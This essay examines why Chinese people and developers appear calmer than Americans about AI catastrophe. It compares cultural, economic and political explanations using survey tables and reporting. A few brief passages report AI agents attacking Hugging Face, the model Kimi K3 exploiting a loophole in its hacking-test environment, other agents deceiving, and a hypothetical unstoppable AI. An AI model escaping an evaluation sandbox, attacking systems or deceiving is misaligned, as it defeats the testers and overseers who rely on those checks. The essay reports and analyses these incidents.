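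Qian calls this attitude the "last bus" mentality, a name she takes from the anthropologist Xiang Biao. Xiang did fieldwork in the northeastern province of Liaoning between 2004 and 2007, and in *The would-be migrant* he described people there who wanted to work abroad. One of them, Sun Dianjun, sold his house and his wife's food stall for $8,300 to pay the fees for a job in Singapore. When he arrived he found it paid $550 a month, and he decided to go home before his contract ended. Xiang concluded that people like Sun knew and cared little about life abroad. He thought they were afraid of being left out of the scramble for wealth at home and saw going overseas as a way to join it.

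Qian believes that this attitude spread from the northeast to the rest of the country and has driven a series of crazes, with people afraid each time that this would be their last chance. Around 2000, crowds filled stadiums to shout English phrases. In the late 2010s, millions of people learned to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI.

That claim is too large to rest on interviews with would-be migrants, who are probably more restless than most people. The best support for it is the public response to Xiang's later work. *Suspension* (Xiang 2021) describes people who work frantically in a present they dislike so that they can escape it, like a hummingbird beating its wings to stay in one place. A video interview on related themes drew 30 million views on one Chinese platform within two weeks in 2019. Many viewers presumably recognised themselves, though watching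 doesn't necessarily mean agreeing.

Qian also quotes the economist Nie Huihua, who compared the reforms of 1998 to major surgery without which the patient would have died. Someone who thinks of AI in this way could sincerely call it beneficial while expecting to be among the people it harms.

### The rush to install OpenClaw

Qian's most recent example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can control a computer to carry out tasks. Chinese users call running it "raising a lobster". Gordon (2026), in *'Raise a lobster'*, describes nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, queuing one Friday in March outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent in Shenzhen to have its engineers install the agent on their laptops.

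Some of what people wrote at the time closely fits Qian's account. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes a Chinese commentator who estimated that any real work with the agent would cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day. The commentator wrote that people who installed it worried about the expense, while those who didn't were afraid of being left out.

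Others simply found the agent useful. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing, who hoped it would help him organise what he knew about his industry. He has no job to lose to AI, so fear of becoming obsolete is less likely to explain his interest.

Local governments also competed to offer subsidies to OpenClaw developers and companies using AI agents, even as Beijing urged caution, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026). Shenzhen and Wuxi introduced policies to support "one-person companies", which an individual runs with the help of agents.

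The craze was also smaller than the photographs suggested. City News Service quotes a technology executive who said at the time that 99% of the public didn't have OpenClaw. The remaining 1% would still be about 14 million people, but they aren't good evidence of the mood of the other 1.4 billion. Some of the enthusiasm didn't last, either. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* reports a backlash from "lobster victims" that prompted regulators to act.

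The episode supports Qian's claim that fear of missing out is part of Chinese enthusiasm, but it doesn't establish how large a part. One way to separate fear from hope is to ask how people would feel if everyone stopped using AI. Those who use it only because their rivals do should be relieved, while those who expect to gain from it should be disappointed. The 2024 survey at Tsinghua and Peking universities included a similar question, about a worldwide pause, and more students opposed the pause than supported it. Hope seems to have been slightly stronger than fear in this group, but these students have better prospects than most people, and some of those who wanted a pause must have been thinking of safety rather than their careers.

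OpenClaw also required its users to give up a little control, because an agent needs broad access to a computer to be useful. People installed it despite official security warnings. But they were risking their files and their money, so their willingness is weak evidence of how they would regard a risk to everyone's lives.

### Culture, memory or incentive?

Whether any of this counts as Chinese culture depends on how old and how native a culture's ideas have to be. The saying about getting beaten came from Stalin and the theory of productive forces from Marx, and Kang Youwei expressly denied that philosophy was to blame. The Century of Humiliation is a Chinese story, but people know it in its present form because schools teach it. If developmentalism is a tradition, it is a modern one that the state maintains and could change much faster than anyone could change Confucianism.

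Personal memory can't be the whole explanation either. Most of the students surveyed in 2024 were born around 2000, after the hunger that Xu's entrepreneurs remember and most of the layoffs. They could have picked up the attitude from parents and teachers. If memory still matters, people in Shenyang, which lost so much in the reforms, should feel more anxious about using AI than people in Shenzhen, where the reforms made many rich. If they feel the same, schools, the media or present incentives probably matter more than what happened in the 1990s.

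The United States is a difficult case for Qian's account, because American factory towns also lost their industries and Americans did not respond by welcoming AI. Qian answers that Americans still believe they can steer or stop the change, while Chinese workers in the 1990s had no way to do either. That is plausible, but it means the layoffs led to enthusiasm only in combination with a boom elsewhere and a lack of political power.

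Afra Wang, a writer who grew up in China, gives power as the main explanation. Wang's *Mandate of AI* (2026) describes a nine-day trip that spring to almost every major Chinese AI company, where researchers had little to say about the long-term social effects of their work. One of Wang's American companions attributed this to humility and a willingness to do unglamorous work. Wang agrees with the observation but calls an explanation based on "Chinese engineering temperament" culturally essentialist, meaning it treats a habit as part of a people's nature.

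In Wang's view, the Chinese state decides what the future will be and the AI industry is one of its tools. Companies therefore leave questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life to the government and the universities it funds. When the visitors asked researchers about their hopes for AI, the researchers repeatedly said they wanted it to replace them. Wang took this as a safe thing to say in front of Westerners who might write it down. If so, what Chinese engineers tell foreign visitors is poor evidence of how they feel about catastrophe, since they might answer differently among friends or in an anonymous survey.

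### Can people want speed and still fear extinction?

Developmentalism is mainly a belief about the harm that stopping would do, so someone can hold it and still think AI is very dangerous. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end in catastrophe. If China alone slowed down, the risk would fall only to 9%, because other countries would carry on, but the chance that a foreign power would come to dominate China would rise from 20% to 60%. Since slowing down would reduce the first risk by 1 percentage point and increase the second by 40, it would be worthwhile only if the official thought a catastrophe more than 40 times as bad as foreign domination.

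Now suppose that every country slowed down together, which cut the risk of catastrophe to 4% and left the chance of domination at 20%. Ignoring the delay to the benefits, the official should favour this slowdown, despite fearing AI no more than before. Developmentalism therefore predicts much more opposition to slowing down alone than to slowing down with others. This prediction fits the view of most of the students, who doubted that AI would be developed safely without US–Chinese cooperation.

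Thompson often heard nearly the same argument in the American AI industry, that the United States can't slow down unless China does. Since people in both countries fear losing a race, that fear can't by itself explain why they differ about the risk of extinction.

The account also doesn't explain why most of the students denied that AI could threaten the human race, so its defenders need a further explanation. People who would lose too much by stopping may persuade themselves that they don't need to stop, or may assume that AI will turn out as well as earlier technologies did. Both explanations are quite likely, but nobody has tested either with Chinese respondents.

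Xiang's work suggests that people might also put the question off. He once asked a taxi driver in Guangzhou, who was working 20 hours a day to buy property in his home town, whether he worried about his health. The driver replied that health was something for the future. Xiang calls this "developmentalism writ small: get rich first, worry about the rest later". Someone who treated AI this way would seldom mention extinction but would take it seriously when asked. That fits the finding that existential risk was the second most common choice when students named their leading concern about AI. It fits their denial of a threat less well, because the driver didn't deny that he was ruining his health.

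The Century of Humiliation could even make people more afraid of AI. It is a story about a proud civilisation that underestimated a technologically superior power and then had to accept its terms. A Chinese reader who replaced the British navy with a superintelligence could use this history to picture humans losing power to AI. But schools teach that the superior power is foreign and the remedy is more technology, so the story probably leads more people to worry about American AI than about AI itself.

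### Discontent, the Wuhan taxi drivers and a long slump

Xiang thinks the hopeful period is already over. He told Liu (2026), in *Xiang Biao on a Society at the Edge*, that Chinese people still work as hard as ever, but now out of fear rather than hope. The unhappiest, in his view, are educated young people from comfortable urban families. Their parents invested heavily in their schooling, but the careers they expected it to lead to disappeared as growth slowed after 2015. *On Sinopessimism, or Junkies of Futility* describes a similar change among young migrant workers, who stayed optimistic despite hard conditions as long as they could expect to move up.

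This mood also shows in how people respond to songs about technology. Qian gives the example of "New Boy", a cheerful 1999 hit that mentions Windows 98 and Pentium computers. In January 2026 state media remade it as "New Bot", about AI and robots. The remake didn't catch on, and people kept listening to the original and commenting that such optimism would never return.

Some workers have tried to stop a new technology. Xu reports that in 2024 taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis. In a letter that spread across the country, they wrote that street-hailed taxis were "on the brink of extinction". Their protest is evidence against the idea that Chinese people always accept new machines, and against Qian's view that they regard adapting as the only permissible response. But driverless taxis continued to spread, so other workers may have drawn the lesson that Qian describes.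 The drivers were also defending their income, and people can oppose robotaxis for that reason without thinking about human extinction.

Chinese answers to Ipsos became more favourable to AI between 2022 and 2025, while growth was slowing and property prices were collapsing, which suggests that optimism about AI doesn't depend on people getting richer every year. Qian's account explains this more easily than gratitude for growth does, because insecure people have more reason to seize new opportunities. Another reason, according to Xu, is that a weak economy can make AI look more necessary, because Beijing hopes AI and robotics will replace property as a source of growth.

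A long slump might still turn people against AI if they came to blame AI for it. Xu writes that people don't currently connect stagnant pay and scarce jobs directly with AI. Xu leaves open whether the positive mood would last if technology companies made more large layoffs over the next year or two, and thinks the government would probably step in to limit the layoffs. In 2025 Chinese labour arbitrators ruled that companies must retrain or reassign workers before replacing them with AI.

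The government might react to a slump differently from the public. Xiang distinguishes ordinary developmentalism, which is faith in the results of growth, from political developmentalism, in which a government relies on the process of growth to justify its rule. He argues that political developmentalism can strengthen as faith in the results fades, because a government that people doubt needs even more to keep the process going. Officials might therefore promote AI harder just as the public tires of it.

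The effect of a slump on fears of extinction is harder to predict. People who no longer expect technology to help them might be more receptive to warnings about it. But judging by the taxi drivers and Liu Shengyu, most of the anger would be about lost work and who owns the machines. People with those worries might dismiss talk of human extinction as a concern of the rich.

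## Do other countries fit the cultural explanations?

Other countries only partly fit the cultural explanations. People in South Korea and Singapore are more hopeful about AI than people in most other rich countries, as would be expected if Confucian influence made people more hopeful, but they are no less worried. People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful than people in rich ones, whatever their religion or philosophy, though fast economic growth doesn't seem to be the main reason.

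Scholars usually count China, Taiwan, Korea, Japan, Vietnam and Singapore as Confucian-heritage societies, meaning that Confucian teaching has shaped them. A fair test of Confucian influence compares them with societies without this heritage.

### Eleven countries

The KPMG and Melbourne survey suits this test because about 1,000 people in each country answered the same questions, between November 2024 and January 2025. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of people in each country who thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. It also gives average worry about AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022. Taiwan, Vietnam and Indonesia did not take part. The labels "emerging" and "advanced" come from the International Monetary Fund, which counts the wealthy Gulf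 states as emerging.

| Country | Economy | Benefits outweigh risks | Worry, 2022 | Worry, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Emerging | 74% | – | – |
| China | Emerging | 69% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| India | Emerging | 55% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | Emerging | 55% | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Emerging | 53% | – | – |
| South Korea | Advanced | 49% | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Singapore | Advanced | 47% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
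| Japan | Advanced | 41% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Germany | Advanced | 37% | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | Advanced | 37% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| United States | Advanced | 35% | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Grouping the countries by heritage gives these averages for the share who saw more benefit than risk:

Confucian heritage: (69 + 49 + 47 + 41) ÷ 4 = 51.5%

Other: (74 + 55 + 55 + 53 + 37 + 37 + 35) ÷ 7 = 49.4%

The groups are 2 points apart, while China and Japan, both in the Confucian group, are 28 points apart. Grouping the same countries by type of economy separates them much better:

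Emerging: (74 + 69 + 55 + 55 + 53) ÷ 5 = 61.2%

Advanced: (49 + 47 + 41 + 37 + 37 + 35) ÷ 6 = 41.0%

That is a gap of 20 points, and the groups don't overlap. The least hopeful emerging economy, the Emirates (53%), ranks above the most hopeful advanced one, South Korea (49%).

Eleven countries are too few to settle much about heritage. Leaving out China lowers the Confucian average to 45.7%, below the non-Confucian average, while leaving out Nigeria lowers the non-Confucian average to 45.3%, below the Confucian one. Fixing this would take more countries, not more interviews in each, since chance moves a sample of 1,000 by only about 3 points. The gap between emerging and advanced economies is more robust, staying at 17 points or more whichever single country we leave out. Some of it may arise because online panels over-represent educated people (87% of the Indian respondents had a degree).

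### Comparing rich countries with rich countries

Comparing countries of similar wealth is a fairer test of heritage, because China is much poorer than Japan or Singapore. Of the 30 advanced economies in the full survey, South Korea and Singapore are the two most hopeful, and Japan ties for ninth with Estonia and Italy. South Korea, Singapore and Japan average 45.7%, compared with 37.2% for the other 27.

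This 8-point advantage is the survey's best support for the harmony explanation. But the three countries also have big electronics industries and governments that have promoted technology for decades, either of which could make people more hopeful. Heritage therefore contributes at most 8 points, unless something else the countries share makes people gloomier.

The same averages allow a rough breakdown of the 34-point gap between China and the United States:

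- About 8 points match the advantage of the three rich Confucian-heritage countries over other rich countries.
- About 12 points match the advantage of the other 16 emerging economies, which average 48.8%, over those same rich countries.
- About 2 points arise because Americans are gloomier than people in the average rich country.
- About 12 points are left over, and belong to China alone.

The breakdown assumes that Confucian heritage would add as much in an emerging economy as in a rich one. Nobody can check this, because China is the survey's only emerging economy with that heritage. If the assumption is roughly right, Confucian heritage explains at most a quarter of the gap in hope.

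### Hope without calm

The heritage advantage disappears on the question about worry. South Korea, Singapore and Japan averaged 3.0 in 2024, as did the ten other rich countries with figures. So did Brazil, India and South Africa, the other emerging economies with figures. China was well below all of them at 2.4.

That difference is also recent. In late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, average worry was 2.6 in both China and the United States. By 2024 it had risen to 3.0 in the United States and fallen to 2.4 in China. But the gap in hope was already wide in 2022.

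If tradition shaped how people reacted to those two years of news about AI, other Confucian-heritage societies should have reacted as China did. Worry rose by 0.2 points in South Korea and by 0.3 in both Japan and Singapore. Excitement rose too in South Korea, from 57% to 75%, the only increase among the 17 countries.

Gillespie and colleagues also asked about 13 specific risks, including cyberattacks, job loss and the loss of human contact, but not about extinction or loss of control. Concern about the 13 risks was almost the same in advanced economies (79%) and emerging ones (78%). In China, 67% of respondents were concerned, the lowest share among the 47 countries.

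### Japan and its robots

Two of the explanations should fit Japan most easily. Besides Confucianism and Buddhism, it has Shinto, a native religion with animist roots, and its comics have had robot heroes such as Astro Boy since the 1950s. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) set out the argument from tradition before testing it. In that argument, if a stone or a tree can have a spirit, a robot could have one too. The neo-Confucian philosopher Zhu Xi, whom many samurai read, did not separate mind from matter, so a thinking machine would not violate a boundary between them.

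MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 academics at Indiana University with 237 at Osaka University, using a questionnaire and an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words. Participants pressed one key for robots and weapons and another for humans and harmless objects, and then the pairings changed. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with weapons presumably associates the two. The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, though it may reflect ideas that people know from their culture but don't hold themselves.

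Both groups preferred people to robots, but the Japanese men's preference was weaker than the American men's by about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the sorting test, both groups found humans more pleasant than robots, to the same degree. Both also linked weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so slightly more strongly. When asked directly, though, both groups said people were more threatening than robots, and the American men said so more firmly.

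These differences are small for a country with a reputation for loving robots, and the samples were not well matched, since 95% of the Japanese academics were men. The researchers concluded that other factors explained Japan's many robots better than attitudes did. For example, Japanese companies that automated a job tended to retrain the worker, while American companies more often dismissed them.

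MacDorman and colleagues also noticed that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto as a reason their country accepted robots, but none admitted to believing in it personally. These researchers seem to have been repeating a popular theory about their country, although a tradition can influence people who don't believe in it. Some also said that robot heroes in comics had drawn them into the field, but their colleagues doubted this.

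Other studies don't support the stereotype either. MacDorman and colleagues describe a 2007 comparison of six nationalities by Bartneck and others, in which Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and the Japanese were concerned about what robots might do to society. Some participants came from online robot forums, so the samples may not have represented their countries well. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) describes the literature on such differences as confused.

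In the KPMG and Melbourne survey, 70% of Japanese respondents were worried about AI and 37% were excited, whereas 43% of Chinese respondents were worried and over 80% were excited. The share of Japanese people willing to rely on AI fell from 43% in 2022 to 21% in 2024. Japanese fiction has featured friendly robots for seventy years, so these results also count against the science fiction explanation.

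### Taiwan and the argument about censorship

Taiwan shares a language and much of its tradition with China, but has a free press. This makes it useful for testing the idea that Chinese people see little risk in technology because censors hide bad news.

Mei Wang (2021), in *How culture and gender shape our view on technology*, describes such a test, in which researchers at WHU, a German business school, and elsewhere asked more than 700 people in Germany, China, Vietnam, Japan and Taiwan about mobile phone payment, nuclear power and autonomous driving. Germans saw more risk and less benefit in all three than the other respondents did. The Japanese were less critical than the Germans even of nuclear power, despite having lived through the Fukushima disaster. Wang rejected censorship as the explanation because people in Taiwan saw about as much risk as people in China did. Rieger, Wang and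 colleagues (2021) inferred in the published paper, *Opinions on Technology*, that the cause was probably a fundamental cultural difference.

The Taiwanese result is good evidence that censorship is not the whole explanation, but weak evidence for Confucian influence. All four Asian societies in the study have a Confucian heritage, and without India or Brazil for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether East Asians are unusually relaxed about technology or Germans unusually anxious. German men saw no more risk and no less benefit than East Asians did, so German women accounted for the entire gap. Confucian influence does not easily explain why German men and East Asians had such similar views.

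The samples were also small. If each country had an equal share of the respondents, that was about 140 people, too few to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two countries. Of the three technologies, only autonomous driving involves much AI, and the study predates ChatGPT.

Politics did matter for state control of social media, which people in China and Vietnam favoured much more than people in Taiwan and Japan. Information can matter too. Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020), in *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, told respondents about the possible good and bad effects of a government score based on a person's behaviour. Chinese approval fell from 53% to 29%, while German approval rose slightly. Some Chinese enthusiasm for technology may therefore depend on what people have heard about it, at least when the state would use it on them. This is less likely to apply to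 AI catastrophe, since Chinese state media have reported warnings about it.

### Different mixtures of tradition

A defender of the harmony explanation can reply that each society mixes its traditions differently, so there is no reason to expect them all to have the same opinion of AI. Japan has Shinto, roughly a quarter of South Koreans are Christian, Singapore has large Malay and Indian minorities, and China went through decades of Maoism.

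This is a reasonable reply if the defender says in advance which part of a culture calms people and how strong it is in each country. If it is Confucian ritual and duty to the family, South Koreans should be calmer than the Chinese, because many South Korean families still perform rites for their ancestors, while China's Communist Party spent years attacking such customs. But South Koreans are more worried. If it is Buddhism, the explanation has to fit other countries that welcome AI. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* lists Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia among the countries most excited about it. Buddhism could explain the excitement in Thailand, but most people in Indonesia and Malaysia are Muslim.

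The reply makes the explanation untestable if the defender looks at the polls first and then attributes Chinese calm to the Chinese mixture and Japanese worry to the Japanese one. Any poll result would fit, because the defender wouldn't have specified what about either mixture leads to calm or worry.

### Does growth do better?

Developmentalism helps explain differences within East Asia that Confucian heritage alone does not. China, the most hopeful of the four Confucian-heritage countries in the survey, had its boom most recently. South Korea and Singapore boomed earlier, and Japan, the least hopeful, has been rich and slow-growing since the 1990s. The Gulf states also fit developmentalism, because they went from poverty to wealth within a lifetime.

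Economic growth explains attitudes much less well elsewhere. Nigeria was the most hopeful country in the survey, although average income there had fallen over the previous decade. In South Africa, where income had stagnated, 51% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Poland's output per person has roughly tripled since 1990 while Italy's has barely grown since 2000, yet 42% of Poles and 41% of Italians held that view. In Ireland, which also grew very fast, 33% did.

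The main thing the hopeful countries have in common is that they are still fairly poor. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI offers people more where it fills a gap, such as a shortage of doctors. On that account, a Nigerian values a medical chatbot because the alternative may be no advice at all, regardless of how fast the country's economy has grown.

Need can't fully explain optimism about technology either. *Global Perspectives on New Technologies*, a study of 7,000 people in seven countries, found more optimism about technological change in Brazil and South Africa than in the five richer countries. But within every country, people with higher incomes were more optimistic. Ambition for a career and status predicted optimism better than income, age or education did. That finding resembles Zilan Qian's description of people scrambling to get ahead, though the study did not include China.

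Ipsos also found that the countries most excited about AI tended to be those that most expected it to help their economies. Developmentalism predicts this, but someone who likes AI will probably answer both questions favourably, so the link may be weak evidence about the cause. Expectations can also come from a national plan. Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) reports that experts contrast the United States with China, Japan and India, where governments tie AI more directly to solving national problems. If so, Japan's plan has done little to reassure its public.

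Hope in developing countries can also fade quickly. Between 2022 and 2024 the share of people who thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44% in Brazil and from 72% to 55% in India. The average Chinese answer to the same question barely changed, from 5.4 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. The share of Brazilians who were worried rose from about half to 75%. Neither developmentalism nor Confucian heritage explains why Chinese people stayed so hopeful, or why they did not become more worried when Indians, Brazilians, Koreans and Japanese did.

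## Which political and practical explanations fit the same facts?

Political and practical explanations fit most of the facts about as well as the cultural ones, and they fit recent changes better. Useful products and confidence in the state help explain why the Chinese public is hopeful about AI. China's lag behind the leading American laboratories and suspicion of American motives help explain why officials and companies rejected the calls to slow down in September 2026. Nobody has yet tested any of these explanations on fear of extinction.

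### Free products and state promotion

Vivian Wang of The New York Times reported in March 2026 that Chinese optimism may come from how companies have used AI. The article, which The Star reprinted, describes driverless taxis in more than a dozen cities, medical chatbots that spare people long hospital queues, and assistants inside mapping and shopping apps. Most of the leading Chinese models are free, and companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. Many American companies have focused on more abstract goals, such as building the most advanced model. People who know AI mainly through everyday apps have little reason to connect it with extinction.

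Many people have this kind of experience. China had more than 600 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 142% in a year, according to a government-controlled agency cited in *Americans are busy getting angry and throwing a fit about AI* (Chan, 2026). One user, a retired engineer in Shanghai, got health advice from a service that monitored his blood glucose. Lin says the chatbot Doubao is so popular for medical questions that people call it "Doctor Doubao".

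But the optimism is older than the chatbots. In the Ipsos survey of January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents already saw more benefits than drawbacks. By the spring of 2025, generative AI had gone from almost no Chinese users to roughly 250 million or more, yet that share had risen only to about 87%. Chatbots may have kept people hopeful, but their initial optimism would have to come from earlier technology, such as paying by phone.

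The government has also promoted AI heavily. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the latest Five-Year Plan, about five times as many as in the previous one. Officials tell people that AI could reduce inequality in health care and help with an ageing workforce. Because the promotion and the products arrived together, national polls can't separate their effects.

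Comparing Chinese cities could help separate the effect of experience with AI from the effect of culture. People in a city with driverless taxis share a culture and national news with people in a similar city that has none, so if they are more hopeful about AI, experience is probably the reason. Researchers could also ask both groups about extinction, because passengers may treat a good taxi ride as evidence about whether a much more capable AI would obey people, even though it is weak evidence.

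### Job prospects

In *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, Wei Wei (2026), a former correspondent for the state broadcaster China Central Television, argues that the difference between young Americans and young Chinese starts with their economic outlooks and job prospects. In a 2025 Harvard poll, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI threatened their job prospects. In a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, 39% were concerned about AI displacing jobs.

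The current job market doesn't fit this argument well. VandeHei puts youth unemployment in China at 19%, about double the American rate. Wei could reply that expectations matter more than current conditions, or that young Chinese people blame the slump rather than AI for their troubles. But if poor prospects made people afraid of AI, we would expect young people in China to be at least as afraid as young Americans.

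Wei's figures are more useful as evidence of change. The Chinese share concerned about jobs fell from 60.5%, about the same as the share in the Harvard poll, to 39%. Gallup found that 48% of young American workers thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, up 11 points from a year earlier. The questions and age groups differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But if a Chinese tradition had made people calm about AI and jobs, it should also have done so when 60.5% were concerned.

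The most common concern in the Chinese survey, at 46%, was that overusing AI would weaken people's own abilities. This concern would not have shown up in a survey with questions only about jobs. Weaker abilities are far less serious than extinction, but the concern is related to Zeng Yi's fear that people will hand over decisions to machines.

### Confidence that the state can switch AI off

Lily Kuo's article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), opens with an AI that American scientists fear nobody could stop. Kuo writes that Beijing could respond by moving to "pull the plug", black out the internet and round up those responsible. On this explanation, Chinese people can believe AI is dangerous and still be calm, because they expect the government to deal with it.

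There is some direct evidence that people think this way. Parents told Vivian Wang they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow the models to produce anything harmful. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports that Chinese policymakers also largely see AI as powerful but governable.

Confidence in the off switch can explain calm even if that confidence is misplaced, as it may well be. A blackout in China would not stop an AI running in another country, or copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. It would also be very expensive. More than a billion people use the app WeChat to run businesses, make payments and talk to each other, and the government wants AI agents and smart devices to be almost as widespread by 2030. The more the country depends on AI, the longer officials might hesitate to turn it off. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted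 in The News International, thinks China's centralised authority may leave it better placed than the United States to respond to an AI disaster, but Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says neither government seems prepared for a real loss of control.

Singapore is a problem for this explanation. Its government is capable and intervenes a good deal in daily life, yet worry about AI rose there between 2022 and 2024, while it fell in China.

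Researchers could test whether trust in the government or a tradition of harmony better explains Chinese calm about AI by asking Chinese respondents about two AIs, one built in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco. The Chinese government can regulate only the first, so people who are calm because they trust the government should be more afraid of the American one. Where an AI was built should matter much less to people who are calm because their tradition accepts non-human minds. The minister of state security has already singled out advanced American models in a warning.

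### What Chinese readers can learn about AI doom

Chinese media have reported the warnings openly. The Global Times report that Cowhig translated had "Doomsday Warning" in its headline. On 8 October 2026, the technology site Kuai Keji reported that Amodei expected AI to pass beyond human understanding and control unless the industry slowed down. Books on the subject are also available in Chinese. A translation of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2015, and Harari's *Nexus* (2024), which warns about AI as a new kind of agent, appeared in Chinese the same year as in English. Their availability doesn't show how many people read them.

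So censorship of the basic idea is a poor explanation. How the media present the idea may matter more. Kuai Keji described a loss of control without mentioning extinction, and ended by reporting that many commentators thought China was right to catch up first and manage the risks later. Another technology site, IT Home, described a "wave of panic" in the American industry and then quoted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, saying that nobody in China talks about AI doom. Zeng Yi's speeches show that Huang was wrong, and a slowdown would reduce demand for the chips Huang sells. But a reader who believed him would conclude that sensible Chinese people don't worry about AI doom.

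Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that in the United States the prospect of human-level AI has always been "the anchor for how everybody sees AI". Americans therefore ask whether each safety incident means that human-level AI is close. Sheehan thinks China's leaders judge each piece of evidence without that conclusion in mind. The same report of an escaped agent could then look like a step towards catastrophe to people in San Francisco and a cybersecurity problem to officials in Beijing.

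Some kinds of story probably also don't reach Chinese readers. A Chinese engineer who resigned and accused both their employer and the regulator of recklessness would be unlikely to get the coverage Jacob Coxon got. Liu Shengyu's gloomy post did spread widely, but he blamed Anthropic, an American company.

An experiment could test how much lack of exposure explains Chinese calm about AI. Researchers would give some Chinese readers a full account of the case for fearing extinction, with the objections, and give others an unrelated article. If the first group became much more worried and stayed worried a month later, lack of exposure would be a good explanation. In the study of government social credit scores, this kind of information sharply reduced Chinese approval. If readers understood the case but were no more worried, a deeper outlook would become a more likely explanation, but so would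 simple distrust of the argument.

### Distance from the frontier

On 17 September 2026 a reporter at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai asked Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, about the American calls to slow down. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports his answer. Xu said American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were, so they might perceive a type of risk that Chinese companies could not. He thought Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, while balancing development against safety. In the fuller version that Huawei published, which IT Home summarised, Xu added that Chinese companies might then feel the same way as the American ones.

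Xu's conclusion is odd as safety advice, since it amounts to approaching a danger in order to see it. It is also convenient for Huawei, China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced AI, which could not make enough to meet demand. But his premise doesn't depend on his motives. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, notes that Zilan Qian, who has no commercial interest in selling chips, similarly told The Wall Street Journal that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because those laboratories are further ahead. Lin found the view widespread in the Chinese industry.

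It is also nearly the opposite of a cultural explanation, because Xu expects Chinese and American developers to react the same way to the same machines.

This explanation works only for people who build AI, because the public in any country learns about dangerous models from the news. Germany and Japan have no frontier AI lab either, yet in 2024 people there were slightly more worried about AI than Americans were.

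If developers become more concerned once they have worked with capable agents, the gap between Chinese and American models suggests when concern should rise in China. VandeHei reports a consensus among experts that Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones, although Chan cites a Stanford report that the gap in performance has "effectively closed". Comparisons of released models also leave out any that American companies haven't released. If half a year is right, Chinese laboratories should have agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 by about January 2027, and their engineers should become more concerned during 2027. If they build such agents, see them misbehave and remain as calm as before, the cultural explanations will look considerably more plausible.

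Some of this may have started already. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in the closed environment where testers were evaluating its hacking ability. Other Chinese agents have shown signs of deception. These incidents make it harder for Chinese developers to say that they haven't encountered the problem.

### Suspicion of the people giving the warning

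Many people in China thought the American calls for caution were an attempt to hold their country back. They had evidence for this in the essay that called for a slowdown, where Amodei wrote of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and supported the chip restrictions that already slow Chinese companies down. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Lin that this made the proposal look hypocritical from a Chinese perspective. Global Times called it part of a Cold War script.

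Suspicion can leave people calm without any difference in values, because a warning is worth less if the speaker would have given it anyway. Suppose two readers each think there is a 5% chance that AI is about to become extremely dangerous. The first believes Amodei would be 80% likely to issue his warning if the danger were real and 20% likely if it weren't. After reading it, this reader should raise the estimate to

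(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 17%.

The second reader thinks Amodei wants to weaken China and would be 80% likely to issue the warning whether or not the danger is real. The warning therefore gives this reader no reason to change the 5% estimate. The two readers could reach these different conclusions even if they grew up with the same books and beliefs.

Suspicion can stop a warning from raising someone's fear, but it doesn't explain why the fear was low beforehand. It also doesn't explain the optimism that Ipsos recorded in 2022, when few people outside the industry had heard such warnings.

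Researchers could easily test the suspicion explanation by showing Chinese readers the same warning, randomly attributed to either Amodei or Andrew Yao. If suspicion matters, the warning should be more persuasive under Yao's name. Explanations based on harmony or friendly robots don't predict this difference, because the warning describes the same machine in both cases.

Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, a China-focused newsletter, extends the suspicion to the whole American debate, including the hardware companies that dismiss the risks. Zhou sees the debate as a contest over money and over who gets to define danger. Many Americans would agree, so this part of the suspicion can't explain much of the difference between the countries. The belief that the warnings are aimed at China can explain more of it, because Americans have no reason to share that belief.

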